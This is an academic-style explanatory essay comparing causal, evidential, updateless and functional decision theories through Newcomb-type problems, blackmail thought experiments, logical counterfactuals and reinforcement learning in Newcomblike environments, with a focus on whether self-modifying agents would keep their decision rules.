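| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
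|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent that can rewrite itself before the message arrives will therefore become a refuser. If it can first do so only after the message arrives, it will not, because becoming a refuser would then convince it that there is a scandal.

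EDT resembles CDT here, but the two rules have different cut-offs. A CDT agent ignores predictions it can no longer influence, while an EDT agent ignores a connection only once it has learned the fact that its act would have been evidence for. In Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent that does not yet know whether the virus is coming would treat becoming a refuser as evidence that its original code leads to refusal, and so that the researcher will hold back. It would therefore make the change and, on this reasoning, escape the blackmail that catches the CDT agent. However, its successor would still pay in cases like Evidential Blackmail if the message had arrived before the rewriting.

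### What would make a rule satisfactory?

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents approximating CDT would not arrive at a satisfactory decision rule by rewriting themselves. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay on the rule that MIRI's researchers favour instead, argues that such complaints assume we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. By that measure, the successor does badly, because it loses $100 million to the researcher, while an agent that would have refused loses nothing.

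Causal theorists reject this measure, as they do when one-boxers point to their wealth. The CDT agent in Retro Blackmail cannot influence what the researcher finds in the original code. Refusers are better off because the researcher never threatens them. If he did release the virus, refusing would cost them $50 million more than paying. Calling the successor unsatisfactory because of its losses assumes that an agent should get credit for a prediction it did not cause, which is the point in dispute.

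Joyce makes a similar reply on behalf of Rachel, a two-boxer, in a passage that Arbital's introduction quotes. Rachel admits to Irene, a one-boxer, that she would have been better off as the one-boxing type. But she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". A CDT agent facing Retro Blackmail can likewise wish its designers had given it different code and still see no benefit in changing the code now.

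Arbital's introduction answers that the predictor in Newcomb's problem isn't prejudiced against any decision rule, because he responds only to what an agent would do. Someone who hit CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they chose, by contrast, would be treating them unfairly. The blackmailer also responds only to whether an agent would pay, not to why. This is a good answer to the complaint that the problem singles out CDT, but it doesn't refute Rachel, since a predictor who responds only to behaviour can still make his prediction before the agent has any influence over it.

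The causal reply therefore blocks the claim that Retro Blackmail refutes CDT. It is a much weaker answer to Soares and Fallenstein's practical concern. They discussed self-modification to ask whether designers could install an imperfect decision rule and leave the system to correct it. A designer who follows CDT should agree with them that this is unsafe. Before she writes the code, her choice causes what the researcher will later find in it, so by CDT she should build an agent that refuses. If she instead installs CDT and trusts the agent to improve itself, it will never make the change she wanted.

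But her own choice also has a cut-off. If the researcher had based his prediction on a study of the designers that he finished before they began work, CDT would tell them to build an agent that pays.

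## Is there a rule that such an agent would keep?

CDT and EDT each have a cut-off, so agents that use them have reasons to rewrite themselves before it arrives. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules meant to remove the cut-off. An agent that used one of these rules might keep it even if it were free to replace it.

### Choosing a policy before looking

One proposal is to evaluate policies instead of acts. An agent that makes *updateless* choices does the following:

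1. It considers every policy, meaning every way of assigning an act to each thing it might observe.
2. It works out the expected utility of each policy with the credences it had before it observed anything.
3. It picks the best policy and, whatever it then observes, does what that policy prescribes.

Wei Dai made this one of the two main ideas of updateless decision theory (UDT), which he proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies. They also compare it to Meacham's rule, which tells an agent to take the action it would initially have wanted to bind itself to.

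An updateless agent still uses evidence. Its policy can be to take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain and to leave it at home otherwise. In most problems, the best policy is to do whatever looks best after updating. The best policy can be different when someone else responds to what the agent would do after a certain observation.

The blackmail with the virus is a case of this kind. Paying costs the agent $100 million, refusing costs it $150 million, and the researcher releases the virus only if he expects payment. Soares and Fallenstein assume he predicts perfectly, but if he is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.99 × $100 million = $99 million, and a policy of refusing has one of 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million. Refusing is the better policy as long as he is right more than 60% of the time.

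This removes one motive for the agent to rewrite itself. Suppose the virus appears and the agent gets a chance to become a CDT agent, and so would pay. Becoming a payer when the virus appears is a policy with the same expected loss as paying, $99 million, and the agent has already rejected it in favour of refusing. More generally, a rewrite matters only if it changes what the agent does after some observation, and the agent compared all such changes at the start.

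The policy costs the agent money in the 1% of cases in which the researcher makes a mistake. The agent then sees a real virus, knows that refusing will cost it $50 million more than paying, and refuses anyway. It refuses for the sake of cases in which the virus never appears, though it knows it isn't in one of them. Soares and Fallenstein admit that this may seem strange. They suggest that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. This helps explain why the policy works, but an agent that can tell it is seeing the virus still loses the extra $50 million.

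Choosing policies is also not enough. If the agent evaluates them with the causal formula, it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because no policy it chooses now can influence the researcher's copy of its original code.

### Fixing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) addresses this second difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality* (2017), and Ben Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that other things may also compute, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. For each possible output, the agent considers what would happen if the procedure gave that output everywhere.

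CDT and FDT differ in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. CDT favours defecting, which gets the agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. Under FDT, the agent supposes that whatever its decision procedure outputs, its copy does the same. FDT therefore favours cooperating, since the agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

The copy does not have to be exact. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent 90% of the time. Since a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting yields (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2. Cooperating yields more as long as the two match more than 75% of the time.

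FDT resembles EDT here, but it gives no weight to a correlation unless the procedure's output lies behind it. The smoking gene does not compute the agent's decision, so FDT holds the chance of disease fixed and recommends smoking. Combined with updateless choice, it gives these results:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, prediction already made | Both boxes | One box | One box |
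| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking gene, before the agent treats its wish as evidence | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Evidential Blackmail, after the message arrives | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Retro Blackmail, before any virus appears | Remain a payer | Become a refuser | Become a refuser |

FDT also removes the instability in Death in Damascus. If the man's procedure had sent him to Aleppo, the appointment book would probably have named Aleppo. Each city is therefore worth 0.01 to him, and he has no reason to change his mind after choosing one. If he could also visit his mother by staying in Damascus, that would be enough reason to stay.

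An FDT agent has less reason to rewrite itself than a CDT agent. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box no matter when the predictor scans its code, so it doesn't matter when it first gets access to that code. But it keeps its rule only if others respond to what it would do, not to how it decides. A predictor who rewards agents for picking whichever option comes first alphabetically would give an FDT agent a reason to change too.

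A game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev raises a related difficulty. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate him perfectly. He has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1.

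Now suppose the agent could first turn itself into a program that always writes 5, and that the human would see this and write 5 as well. The agent would then win $5 instead of $1, so it would give up its rule. As with the billionaire's offer, no rule could be safe from every incentive to give it up.

### What if the procedure had given another output?

FDT and UDT both need an account of what would be true if a procedure gave an output that it doesn't give. A deterministic decision procedure gives only one output for each problem, so supposing that it gives another is contradictory, like supposing that a program that always adds correctly outputs 5 for 2 + 2. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions *logical counterfactuals* and say that nobody has a satisfactory theory of them.

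They consider two attempts. The first uses a graph of what depends on what, as causal theorists do, and adds a node for the agent's procedure. The agent must then find every place in the world where that procedure is computed, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. It must also know how the procedure affects imperfect models of itself. If an opponent matches the agent only 80% of the time, the graph still needs an arrow of the right strength to that opponent, and there is no general method for supplying one.

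The second attempt uses proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof that the outcome follows if its procedure outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The agent finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's copy would refuse too, so it refuses.

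This method can go wrong because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a program might always output "Low" when High, Medium and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and it follows that *if* it outputs "Medium", the result is 3, or any other number. The method may then select Medium as the program's best policy.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that an agent evaluating its own procedure avoids this error. If the agent could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, and so it would choose it. No such proof therefore exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the method gives no guidance when the agent can't prove a policy's outcome, as happens whenever chance plays a part.

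These difficulties affect the claim that an FDT agent would keep its rule. That claim depends on the agent being able to work out what would follow from each possible rewrite. This looks easy in cases with exact copies, but in other cases nobody has yet defined the right answer.

### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the rule would give bad advice even if a satisfactory definition were available. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he also believes that his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist.

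Suppose that not existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life as a parent 1, and a happy life without children 10, and that he is sure his father used FDT. If the procedure outputs "have no child", his father has none either, so he never exists, which is worth 0. If it outputs "have a child", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 1. If he follows FDT, he therefore has the child. But he already exists, and nothing he does now could change that. A son who followed CDT would have no child and have a life worth 10.

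Schwarz uses the case to turn the argument from wealth against FDT, since here its followers do worse than followers of CDT.

A defender of FDT can reply that the comparison is unfair because the follower of CDT is lucky to have had a father who used FDT. If each son's father had used the same rule as his son, followers of CDT would not be born, and followers of FDT would at least have lives worth 1. This is a fair point about which rule one should want a whole family to follow. But two-boxers make much the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, and someone who dismisses the complaint in one case needs a reason to accept it in the other.

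The man would also keep his rule. If he could switch to CDT before deciding, he would conclude, using FDT, that his father would have switched too, so he would refuse. An agent's willingness to keep a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule serves the agent well.

### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that one-boxing needs no new kind of dependence. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. He now thinks that causal theorists should take one box, because their models represent the agent's act and its effects but omit the decision that causes the act.

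Spohn calls a model that includes this decision "reflexive". Eells had already put the decision into the picture. The two men disagree about what else it causes:

- **Eells:** an unknown common cause produces the prediction, and it also produces the decision, which produces the act.
- **Spohn:** the decision itself produces both the prediction and the act.

Eells's account supports taking both boxes, by the metatickle argument. On Spohn's account, deciding to take one box helps cause the prediction that leads to that box being filled, so the ordinary causal formula favours taking one box once the agent applies it to decisions.

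He explains the idea with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist offers someone $10,000 to form the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. If a brain scanner finds the intention at midnight, he gets the money whether or not he then drinks. At noon he will have no reason to drink. He can foresee this, so it seems he can't honestly form the intention.

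Spohn replies that the relevant decision takes place before midnight. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. A rational person therefore decides to drink, and does so at noon. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again at noon has not yet decided.

This is still a causal theory, because Spohn ignores evidence that doesn't come from the decision's own effects. He would not tell a carrier of the smoking gene to give up smoking. But he describes a variant in which the wish to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the wish, and so would not smoke.

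Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn's account than the toxin puzzle. The chooser usually learns of the boxes after the predictor has acted, so her decision seems to come too late to cause the prediction. Spohn suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to the way people believe that no polar bears live in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

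This is a serious weakness for an agent that can rewrite itself. At noon, once the scanner has finished, such an agent could delete its plan to drink. Spohn's agent would leave the plan in place only if its earlier decision also ruled out such changes. Spohn's account also keeps a version of CDT's cut-off. If a predictor relied on the agent's genes, and no decision affected those genes, Eells's picture would be right and the agent should take both boxes. FDT recommends one box only if the prediction depends on the procedure's output, but it doesn't require the decision to come first.

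### Being the prediction

A causal theorist can also get to one-boxing by changing the agent's beliefs about where she is. A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the chooser. If the simulation is good enough, the chooser can't be sure that she isn't the simulated one. If she is, her choice causally determines whether the million is there.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far this idea can go. ("Ex ante" means "beforehand".) Suppose the chooser thinks it equally likely that she is real or simulated, and that she cares about the real chooser's money in either case. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she is real. On average it is better by

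(0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $499,500

so CDT recommends it. It would do so at any credence above about 0.1% that she is in the simulation.

Other problems are less simple, because the environment may depend on the agent's policy in a complicated way. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora must choose twice, with a drug that makes her forget the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She may choose by a chance device. If she cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

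F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea. If Dorothea thinks she is equally likely to be any of the seven, she is 6/7 confident that she is in a simulation.

With these credences, three of her policies are ratifiable by the causal test. Their values beforehand are 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²:

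| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility beforehand | Among all her policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Neither best nor worst |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Worst |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Best |

Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is always ratifiable if two conditions hold. First, the environment's response must change smoothly as the agent's policy changes, so that F has a slope everywhere. Second, the agent, its copies and anything else that depends on its policy must randomize independently of one another. When F is continuous but not smooth, they can approximate it with simulations, and as the number of simulations grows, some ratifiable policies of the approximate problems approach the best policy.

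The proof works because the causal value of an act, averaged over all the places where the agent might be, measures how a slight shift towards that act would change the value of the whole policy. At the best policy, no slight shift is an improvement. Slight shifts also bring no first-order improvement at a minimum where the curve is flat, so Dorothea's worst policy passes too. If she has settled on never cooperating, each single act of defection looks right to her. She would find the better policy only by comparing whole policies, and if she could then rewrite herself, she would abandon a ratifiable policy.

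The second condition matters too. Cooper and colleagues return to the seller who puts $3 in a box that he expects the buyer not to take, and charges $1 for either box. In their version, he simulates the buyer once. If the simulated buyer takes a box, he puts the money in the other one, and if she takes neither, he fills one at random. If the real and simulated buyers can each toss their own coin, the buyer's best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains her $0.50 on average.

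Now suppose the real and simulated buyers' coins always land the same way. The real buyer then always takes the box the simulated one took, finds it empty and loses $1, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But this policy is not ratifiable. If the agent expects to buy nothing, she thinks each box has a 50% chance of holding $3, and buying one looks better by $0.50. Under CDT, she should therefore buy as long as she gives any credence to being the real buyer, even if she believes she may be a simulation.

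Cooper and colleagues also prove that if F can jump suddenly, the best policy may not be ratifiable under any reasonable credences about where the agent is. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to situations its policy makes impossible.

### What a learning agent settles on

The agents so far know how their environment responds to them, but many artificial agents have to learn this by trial and error. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward that each act brings, adjusts the estimates with experience, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (James Bell and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards depend on the agent's policy, such a learner cannot converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement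 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem.

The reason is easy to see in a small version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent box holds $1. Suppose that a predictor reads how often the agent takes one box and fills the opaque box equally often:

| How often the agent takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
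|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | $9.50 | $10.50 | $9.55 |
| 50% of the time | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 5% of the time | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.45 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns $1 more than taking one. A learner that tries each act often enough will learn this and take both boxes more often. As it does, its overall average falls from almost $10 towards $1. The learner never compares one row with another, so it ends up with the only ratifiable policy, which is also the worst available. According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell and colleagues also showed that such learners may fail to reach the best policy.

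Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that does compare the rows. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, which lets an agent hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. Much like Γ-Maximin, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the hypotheses in the set.

The approach also changes how an agent learns. Ordinary updating discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. An infra-Bayesian agent records the reward it would have expected in them and adds that amount to its later calculations. Each hypothesis has its own amount, so these additions can affect which hypothesis is least favourable. This is meant to make the agent's later evaluations agree with its earlier ones, which would remove a motive for the agent to rewrite its rule.

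The Newcomb experiment used the same $10 and $1, with predictors of varying accuracy. If a predictor is right with probability a, always taking one box is worth 10a dollars on average, and always taking both is worth 10(1 − a) + 1:

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.00 |

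The agent took both boxes when the predictor's accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to learn them. It also didn't need the new way of updating, because there was nothing to observe before choosing.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas EDT takes one box without modelling the causal structure accurately. The experiment can't support that distinction, because an EDT agent with the same information would make the same choice and win the same amount. A better test would be a problem like the smoking gene, where acts and outcomes share a cause that the agent's policy doesn't affect.
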